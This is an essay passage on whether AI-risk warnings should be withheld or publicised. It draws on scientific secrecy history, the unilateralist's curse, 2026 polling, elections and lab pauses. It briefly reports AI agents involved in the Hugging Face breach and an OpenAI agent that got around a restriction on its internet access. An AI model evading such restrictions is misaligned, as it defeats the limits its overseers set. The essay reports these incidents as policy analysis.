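People using a rating scale can also say they are very worried about everything, but newspapers, funders and regulators have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects those choices. Müller and Spielkamp mention $336 million that Open Philanthropy has put into AI safety research. That money is a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms, and a donor who fears extinction might have spent it on pandemics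 instead. Legislators' time is a better example, because a committee that devotes its hearings to superintelligence has fewer left for deepfakes. Measuring that effect would require comparing what parliaments did about present harms before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became common, and the release of ChatGPT shortly before then would make the comparison hard to interpret.

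## Whether silence can be kept, and whether it works

Limiting what the public hears about AI risk achieves little if somebody else tells them anyway, or if everyone keeps quiet and the dangerous work goes ahead at the same speed. Physicists and virologists have run into both problems with discoveries they thought too dangerous to publish.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

Suppose ten researchers know an idea that would do harm if it got out. Each decides independently whether to publish it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. The idea stays private only if all ten judge correctly:

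chance that someone publishes = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If ten researchers independently decide whether to release an idea that should stay private, and each has a 90% chance of deciding correctly, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The group's average opinion may be sound, but the most optimistic member acts, and that member is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason. If the ten researchers made a fresh decision every year, the idea would have only about a 0.5% chance of staying private for five years.

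These figures depend on people making mistakes independently. Researchers who read the same forum and talk regularly will tend to agree, which makes it less likely that one of them publishes alone, but they may all be wrong at once. The example also depends on publication being harmful. When publication is useful, a group benefits from having many members who can publish, because the idea gets out even if only one of them is willing to publish it.

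Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. She might start by comparing evidence with the others, although the disagreement may be about whether to share a dangerous idea in the first place. If she can't consult them, she can imagine that she is the only one in favour and demand a wider margin of safety. In one version of their model, if only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever she expects any benefit, but if four people could each act alone, each should go ahead only if her estimate of the benefit exceeds the typical size of her errors.

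She can also keep her own opinion but let a law, a custom or a majority vote decide what she does. Voting would work extremely well in the example, because at least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

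The curse also applies when any one person can block an announcement. If any of an AI safety organisation's ten staff can veto the release of information that would benefit the public, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a real example. Letting anyone block a release therefore causes as many mistakes as letting anyone approve it, but the mistake is to withhold useful information rather than to release harmful information.

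The strongest objection to conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear whether universal conformity would have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. They answer the historical objection by saying that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower criticism that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting everyone who can act alone, including those who already allow for it.

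### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's reply

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard already wanted nuclear scientists to keep secrets, but most of them thought his fears absurd. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

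A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the question, and said he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi also wrote to Paris two days later, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

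The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to withhold the finding, and Fermi, though he disliked the idea, agreed to accept the majority's decision because "after all this is a democracy". On 31 March another friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris and proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to help.

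Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, and expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. He also feared that others would publish first and that his team would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The plan seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, since neither Fermi nor Niels Bohr had written in support of it. Because of a misleading American news release, the French also believed that the Washington group had already announced the discovery.

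On 22 April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Much as the model predicts, one laboratory's decision to publish had ended the secrecy for everyone. But in the model each person considers only whether publication would do good, whereas Joliot-Curie also doubted that everyone else would stay silent. A person who expects the secret to come out anyway has little reason to sacrifice her own career to keep it.

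The secret might not have lasted even if he had agreed. Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* credits two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and L. I. Rusinov, with similar results. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also noticed the possibility in 1939. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind after war broke out and he began to fear a German bomb. Bostrom et al. say that Rotblat started the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues, whereas Weart traces official British research to the French paper.

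### The graphite measurement

Silence held much better a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a common form of carbon, could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked them not to publish their measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, took Szilard's side.

German scientists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians, notably Mark Walker, consider the measurement less important. German army officials apparently learned that purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive, and in 1942 they concluded that no bomb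 would be ready in time to matter. Even on Weart's account, silence helped only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong. Because of the same silence, British scientists, who were allies, kept thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted how a reactor could produce what we now call plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley who knew nothing of the connection with bombs published the first step of the same process. People can't hold back a dangerous result unless someone tells them why it is dangerous. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that read papers on fission before American journals printed them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, and within weeks he had stopped all sensitive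 publication without government help. When Berkeley scientists discovered plutonium itself that winter, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*. The details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*.

### The gap in the journals

By 1942 Flerov was in the Soviet forces, and when he found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as The New York Review of Books recounts from the work of the historian David Holloway. Even ordinary readers could learn of the censorship from a wartime item in TIME, which reported that scientific publications had adopted it voluntarily and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out only once a month.

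The letter's effect is uncertain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. The Wilson Center attributes the small programme Stalin began around the end of 1942 to pressure from Soviet scientists and reports from spies.

Soviet leaders had plenty of information in any case. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for military use of atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. Senior Soviet scientists thought it impractical, and the government decided against a military programme. By 1945 Stalin and his closest colleagues knew a great deal about the American project from their spies, yet according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) they still felt no urgency. According to Physics Today's review of *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, they made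 the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima.

The Soviet government had much of the information for four years but did little with it because its leaders weren't convinced. This supports the worry about attention hazards more than the case for hiding facts. Once Hiroshima convinced them, they moved quickly, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. According to the foreword to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, American strategists had assumed that it was about a decade away from a usable one.

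### The bird flu papers

A similar dispute arose in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

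In December an American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The editors were willing, provided that flu researchers and health officials who needed the details could still get them. Nobody managed to set up a system for this. Someone would have had to decide who around the world qualified, and a text that hundreds of them had read would probably not have stayed secret for long.

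In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, partly so that laboratories monitoring wild viruses could watch for the dangerous mutations. The advisory board then examined revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. No misuse has come to light since, but this can't show that publication was wise, because the feared disaster was always unlikely in any given year.

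### When silence lasts

The hydrogen bomb is another case. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only a few governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, when staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it as a protest against nuclear secrecy.

| Secret | Who held it | Where else people could get it | How long it had to last | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
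| Number of neutrons per fission, 1939 | Several laboratories | Laboratories in other countries | Until the danger passed | Published within weeks |
| Graphite measurement, 1940 | A few people at Columbia | A German experiment, which went wrong | The war | Kept |
| H5N1 methods, 2011 | Two teams, reviewers and officials | Other flu laboratories | Indefinitely | Published within a year |
| Hydrogen bomb mechanism | A few governments | Outsiders who could work it out | Indefinitely | Kept for over two decades |

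Silence worked best when few people knew a specific technical fact, nobody else could supply it, and they needed to keep it secret only for a limited time. A time limit also makes people more willing to cooperate. Breit's authors gave up publishing only during the war, and by April 1946 the army itself wanted to release much of the withheld research, according to APS News (2024). *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript on the futility of scientific secrecy that nine young physicists wrote soon after the war.

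General ideas are much harder to contain than measurements. *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) reports that in June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station not to mention atomic energy. The next year *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story about a uranium bomb. Investigators visited the magazine's editor, who told them that the author had used published sources and that readers would notice if stories about atomic energy suddenly disappeared.

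### The argument about AI, before 2014 and now

The argument that AI could be dangerous has never met these conditions very well. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines might eventually take control, and films had made the idea familiar long before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Fewer people knew the detailed version, but they had put it on public websites. It also contains no fact that only a laboratory could discover, so a thoughtful stranger could work out much of it alone. And silence would have had to last until somebody solved alignment, which might take decades.

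Saying less in public before 2014 could still have affected how much attention the argument received. Bostrom could have written only for journals instead of publishing *Superintelligence*, and MIRI could have avoided conferences where founders met investors. Perhaps Altman and Musk would then have started OpenAI later, or not at all. This is the strongest case for silence, because a few people's choices mattered and most of the industry wasn't yet interested. But even here, silence would have produced a delay of unknown length, and only if nobody else had written a similar book.

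By 2026 even that opportunity has gone. The heads of the leading laboratories have signed warnings of extinction, their staff have published an open letter, and a book on the subject has become a bestseller. For 1,000 people to have an even chance of keeping an argument secret, each would need to have less than a 0.07% chance of revealing it. Far more than 1,000 people already know the argument about AI risk. If well-known researchers all stopped discussing it at once, journalists would want to know why, as Flerov did.

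Secrecy is still likely to work for some technical findings. Suppose a tester finds a way round one model's safeguards, and the company can fix the flaw within a month. Few people know about the flaw, it is specific, and it needs to stay secret only until it is fixed. Computer security researchers routinely report a flaw to the software company before publishing it.

### What self-censorship costs AI safety research

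When researchers keep their findings from one another, alignment research loses the criticism that would expose its mistakes. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its new research private by default. Two years later it admitted that the programme had largely failed, but outsiders had seen too little of the work to learn much from it. Many scientists had warned Szilard in the 1930s that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it down.

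Secrecy can also lead to the disclosures it is meant to prevent. The Berkeley physicists published a step towards the bomb because nobody had told them what the work could be used for. A young AI researcher might likewise publish a method that makes systems more capable if the people who understand its risks think it too dangerous to explain them to her.

A student who withholds her best result may also lose a job to someone less careful, because universities and companies hire people largely for what they have published. Szilard thought of this in 1939 and suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for it. Breit's promise to print withheld papers later with their original dates addressed part of the same problem, and AI safety organisations could copy it cheaply.

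If developers are bound to need an idea, somebody will eventually publish it, so a safety researcher who thinks of it first can wait until then and build on it openly. If the wait is only a month, she gives up little but barely slows developers down, whereas a three-year wait may delay them substantially but also keeps the idea from every other safety researcher during that time.

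## Whether public concern slows AI development

Silence about AI risk may achieve little, but it doesn't follow that speaking out achieves more. People who campaign publicly for a halt expect a series of effects, each of which depends on the one before:

1. People hear the warning.
2. They rank it high among the country's problems.
3. They act on it politically.
4. Governments or companies respond.
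5. Development slows.

Wilson, who puts the theory most strongly, thinks history shows that public concern drives government action and not the other way around. But governments and companies can act without public pressure. A minister may act because a scientist convinced her, and a company may stop a project because one of its systems attacked somebody. Campaigners can take credit for a slowdown in development only if the public helped cause it.

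### Hearing the warning

By the autumn of 2026, many Americans took seriously the idea that AI might destroy humanity. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Extinction ranked last among the dangers, as it had in the message tests, but a third of all adults is far more people than read LessWrong.

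People can believe in a danger without worrying about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all. He concludes that people haven't grasped what they say they believe. But they may have grasped it and decided, as most of us do about our own deaths, that they can't do anything useful about it for now.

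Public concern about AI fell after 2023 and then rose again, even as warnings accumulated. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults said AI does more harm than good in 2023, the year of the two open letters, compared with 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Wilson says that extinction largely dropped out of the major media after the 2023 statement, and that even OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman that November was covered as a boardroom fight. Fading coverage could explain why concern fell, though people were also getting used to chatbots that helped them with their work.

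### Support for rules, and how much people care

Polls that ask about regulating AI in different ways find high support for it. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

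Quinnipiac's wording is better than most because it includes a downside, but slower development isn't much of a downside to people who already think it is going too fast. A question that included higher prices, or China taking the lead, would be a harder test.

Far fewer people name AI as the country's most important problem than say they are concerned about it. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) reports answers to an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face breach, only 1% gave answers that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology.

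Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. The cost of living led with 15%, and fewer than 4% named AI. The question was part of Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), which reached 3,554 adults. Puck (2026), a news company, let voters choose two issues from a list, and 4% chose AI while 45% chose the cost of living.

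| Survey | How people could answer | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | In their own words, the most important problem | 1% (all technology) |
| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July 2026 | In their own words, one issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% |
| Puck, July 2026 | First and second choice from a list | 4% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026 | Every issue among the most important to their vote | 35% |

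The last row comes from a poll of 1,119 adults that EconoTimes describes, in which 85% named the economy. The figures are compatible because a voter who can pick as many issues as she likes will often include AI, but will drop it when she has to choose between them. A politician with one speech to give or one bill to push through also has to choose.

Senior congressional staff seem to have judged this correctly. In April 2026, only 6% of them put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters that November, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

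### From worry to votes

A small group of voters can still affect an election if its members will switch candidates over an issue. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 voters rank AI as their top issue, about the same share as in Puck's survey. If 15 of them switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates changes by 30 votes per 1,000, or three percentage points, which is enough to decide many close races. The gap doesn't change if those 15 would have voted for the same candidate anyway.

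In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters acted mostly against data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says the same opposition helped shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

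CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than party.

The evidence from campaign spending is less clear. AI companies and investors put $79 million into 68 congressional races through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But it was a bad year for Republicans, and most of those in close races lost whichever side of the industry had backed them. The losers included candidates funded by Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic.

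In June, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters rejected the issue.

Opposition to data centres has not really been about superintelligence. *AI #179 Part 2*, from Zvi's weekly review of AI news, quotes a commentator who complained that protests against data centres are almost never about AI killing everyone, and are usually about water and farmland. Zvi agrees that people oppose data centres almost entirely for the wrong reasons. However, CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good are also more opposed to data centres, so a general dislike of AI may be part of the motive, and warnings about AI risk may have contributed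 to that dislike.

Frontier AI needs data centres, but blocking one does not slow development if the developer builds in another county or country instead. Local refusals would begin to hold back training only if they became so common that companies ran short of sites with enough electricity.

Other people worry about AI but do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*. He believed at least part of the warning about AI, but said there was nothing he could do to control how it would all end.

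### What followed the letters of 2023 and 2025

AI laboratories kept training models after the first open letter of 2023, and Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company that summer. Governments responded more than the laboratories did. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

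Few voters had asked for any of these measures. Expert persuasion was probably the more direct cause, since ChatGPT had startled officials and a small number of scientists and executives could get meetings with them. Popular culture also played a small part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while staying at Camp David, and that it gave him much more to worry about.

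These gains were fragile because a policy that depends on persuading a few officials can disappear when those officials leave. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and hardly any voters held it against him. Public support might have protected the order, but only if people had cared enough to notice its revocation.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed it, as did more than 100,000 members of the public. No government introduced such a ban in response. In December Trump signed an order intended to discourage states from regulating AI.

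Two states did so anyway. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025, before the statement appeared, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. SB 53 grew out of a report by academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, so experts were again more directly involved in the decision than the public was. Legislators also knew that such laws were popular, which must have made it easier to vote for them against the industry's wishes. Companies lobby hard on details that most voters never hear about. Axios reports that Bores told followers OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

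The two laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't limit how powerful a system may be or how quickly a company may build the next one, so a developer can obey both without slowing down.

### The breach, the pauses and the accord

According to Axios, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. The company stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and within days it said that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The breach delayed some of OpenAI's projects by weeks during a very productive summer.

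OpenAI paused more training in September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. In both pauses, an incident was a more direct cause than public concern. Long before July, most people had told pollsters that they wanted stricter rules, and OpenAI had kept training.

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that summer are harder to classify as members of the public. Although they spoke publicly, their influence came from their expertise and from the fact that OpenAI and its rivals can't easily replace them. Transformer had argued in the spring that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large companies than researchers writing papers on alignment. The signatories were both workers and researchers. When reporters in Congress asked Altman about the letter, he called it very important and said OpenAI had helped with its wording.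 When another reporter asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he said he wouldn't use that word, though he thought everyone had an interest in pacing development as models became more capable.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, came from even further inside the industry. It proposed placing outside evaluators within companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find problems, but they do not slow a laboratory unless they have the authority to stop its work. In the same week, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and OpenAI's chief scientist had written that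 no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These people were mainly persuading one another, and the recent breach was still on their minds.

However, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. If he is right about China, even a very worried American public could stop AI development only in the United States.

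The breach led to at least one bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, which would require large developers to be able to shut down a model, or cut off its customers, in a crisis. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn much of the Californian and New York approach into national law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently stop states from making their own rules. Zvi thinks that is a lot to give up, especially since a single official could decline to enforce the national rules. Altman told reporters that the breach had "not really" come up in his meetings with lawmakers.

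On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Public pressure is a more plausible cause here than in the other cases. An election was five weeks away, and about two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Fear of the technology seems unlikely to have moved him, since he has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing development. But he may have signed partly to satisfy the companies' own leaders, who had been asking for restraint.

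We would also expect an unenforceable accord from a politician whose voters are worried about AI but won't vote on it, because he can show that he has done something and few people will check. In the ABC News poll two weeks later, two-thirds of Americans still said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

### Whether AI will divide the parties as climate change did

Public warnings might also do harm by turning AI risk into a partisan issue. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who had previously studied cognitive biases, raised this concern in a 2023 forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*. He noted that about half of the American public became more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence for it grew stronger. His source was a 2013 article by the political scientist Deborah Guber, who used Gallup polls to show Democrats and Republicans moving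 apart on global warming.

Herd doubts that evidence simply backfires. When people resist it, he blames motivated reasoning, in which people more easily think of arguments for what they would like to believe, and the social rewards of agreeing with friends. In 2023 he thought this was not yet a problem for AI, because most people had no firm view of the risk and neither party had adopted the issue. He wanted campaigners to use each new scare to win people over before positions hardened. He advised them to listen, show respect and avoid expressing more certainty than their listeners could understand. He thought a speaker who announces 99% certainty that humanity is doomed will lose a busy audience before explaining the assumptions.

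By late 2026 the parties differed on AI, but not nearly as much as on climate change.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% |
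| Opposed to a new data centre in their community | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The first row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey conducted from 18 to 21 September, and the others come from the ABC News poll. Democrats and Republicans differ by 13 to 26 percentage points on these questions, but often by more than 50 on climate change. More importantly, most Republicans want the government to do more about AI, whereas most have long thought that people exaggerate global warming.

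Some less encouraging signs suggest that AI may be becoming a partisan issue. In April, about equal shares of Americans trusted each party more on AI, but by October the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, with about half trusting neither. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 80% approve of his handling of AI, while other Republicans are evenly split. Anger about data centres also helped Democrats win elections, which gives them a strong reason to keep campaigning on the issue.

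Guber stressed that ordinary voters take their cues from party leaders. If that happened with climate change, Herd's advice on tone may matter less than he hopes, because Trump can call even a humble campaigner's warning a hoax, as he did with global warming. The best protection would then be to recruit Republican politicians early, as Lieu did with Moran.

Partisan division matters because Democrats alone can't override a presidential veto. Even if they controlled Congress and passed a bill to slow AI, they wouldn't have the required two-thirds of both houses. Campaigners who want results before Trump leaves office in January 2029 therefore have to persuade either him or a large number of Republicans.

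### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Americans have campaigned against a man-made catastrophe before, and on a much larger scale. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to fit on a badge. In June 1982 up to a million people marched for it in New York, and that November voters approved it in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. In polls, about seven in ten Americans supported it.

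Politicians responded to a limited extent. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in the autumn.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million people watched ABC's film *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and the slow deaths of the survivors. Both supporters and opponents of a nuclear freeze expected the film to transform public opinion. In a study subtitled *The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama*, William Adams and colleagues compared polls taken just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in views on defence or arms control. Viewers seem to have thought about nuclear war more often for a while. Most of them already believed that it would be terrible, and confirming that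 belief doesn't settle whether to build more missiles.

A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people must have favoured the freeze but still voted for Reagan, much as many Republicans in 2026 opposed data centres but still voted Republican.

Reagan had seen the film before it was broadcast, also at Camp David. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of the freeze would have agreed about preventing nuclear war but not about the deterrent. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. This went further than a freeze, which would have left existing missiles in place, but it covered far fewer kinds of weapons.

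Historians still disagree about how much the nuclear freeze campaign contributed to arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that such movements have pushed American presidents towards arms talks, and that the freeze campaign helped persuade Reagan to negotiate in 1982. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, or to the alarm in late 1983, when Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. The campaign probably made it politically harder for Reagan to appear uninterested in negotiation, but it did not win the freeze it demanded.

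AI campaigners have more to teach the public than the 1983 film *The Day After* did, because most people then already knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, while most people still know very little about superintelligence. But it's discouraging for them that the nuclear freeze campaign had a simple demand, huge crowds and majority support for several years, and both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons throughout.

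### A world without the warnings

No one can observe what governments and companies would have done in 2026 if people who feared superintelligence had kept quiet. The best available substitute is to look for the immediate cause of each decision, but this favours incidents such as breaches, which happen on a particular day, over warnings, which work slowly.

Warnings and incidents may also depend on each other to raise public concern. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened in American cinemas 12 days before the real accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The accident frightened people partly because they already knew a story like it. Similarly, when Lieu heard about the Hugging Face incident, he described an AI that had "gone rogue". Without decades of talk about rogue AI, he might have called it a security fault and left it to the engineers.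 But American orders for new reactors had already collapsed before 1979, mostly for economic reasons, so it would be easy to overstate how much the film and the accident slowed nuclear power.

The employees who asked for a slower pace raise the same difficulty. Many of them had presumably read Bostrom or Yudkowsky years earlier, and some may have joined a laboratory for that reason. If nobody had written about superintelligence, OpenAI might have had no employees who wanted to pause, but it might also never have existed, in which case its agents would not have broken into anything.

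In a smaller comparison, campaigners could pick congressional districts at random, spend a year explaining the risk to voters in half of them, and then compare how the representatives from the two halves vote on bills like Lieu's. This would test whether informing voters changes what politicians do, which polls can't measure. It would cost a few million dollars, less than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

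## Who has the right to decide what others hear

Suppose that withholding information about superintelligence from voters lowered the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%. That would save an enormous number of lives on average, but it would take away the voters' say in a decision about their own survival. Anyone who thinks that only results matter should support withholding the information. Others think it would wrong the voters even if it worked. Philosophers were debating similar cases long before anyone worried about AI.

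### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes teaching citizens that they come from the earth already sorted into classes of gold, silver and bronze. Only the rulers would know that this was a myth. The classic modern argument for such secrets comes from Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, a book that first appeared in 1874. He was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by how much they add to everyone's happiness. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

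1. An action is right if it produces at least as much happiness as anything else the person could do.
2. How much happiness it produces can depend on who finds out, because other people may copy it badly or lose respect for a useful rule.
3. The same action can therefore be right in secret and wrong in public.

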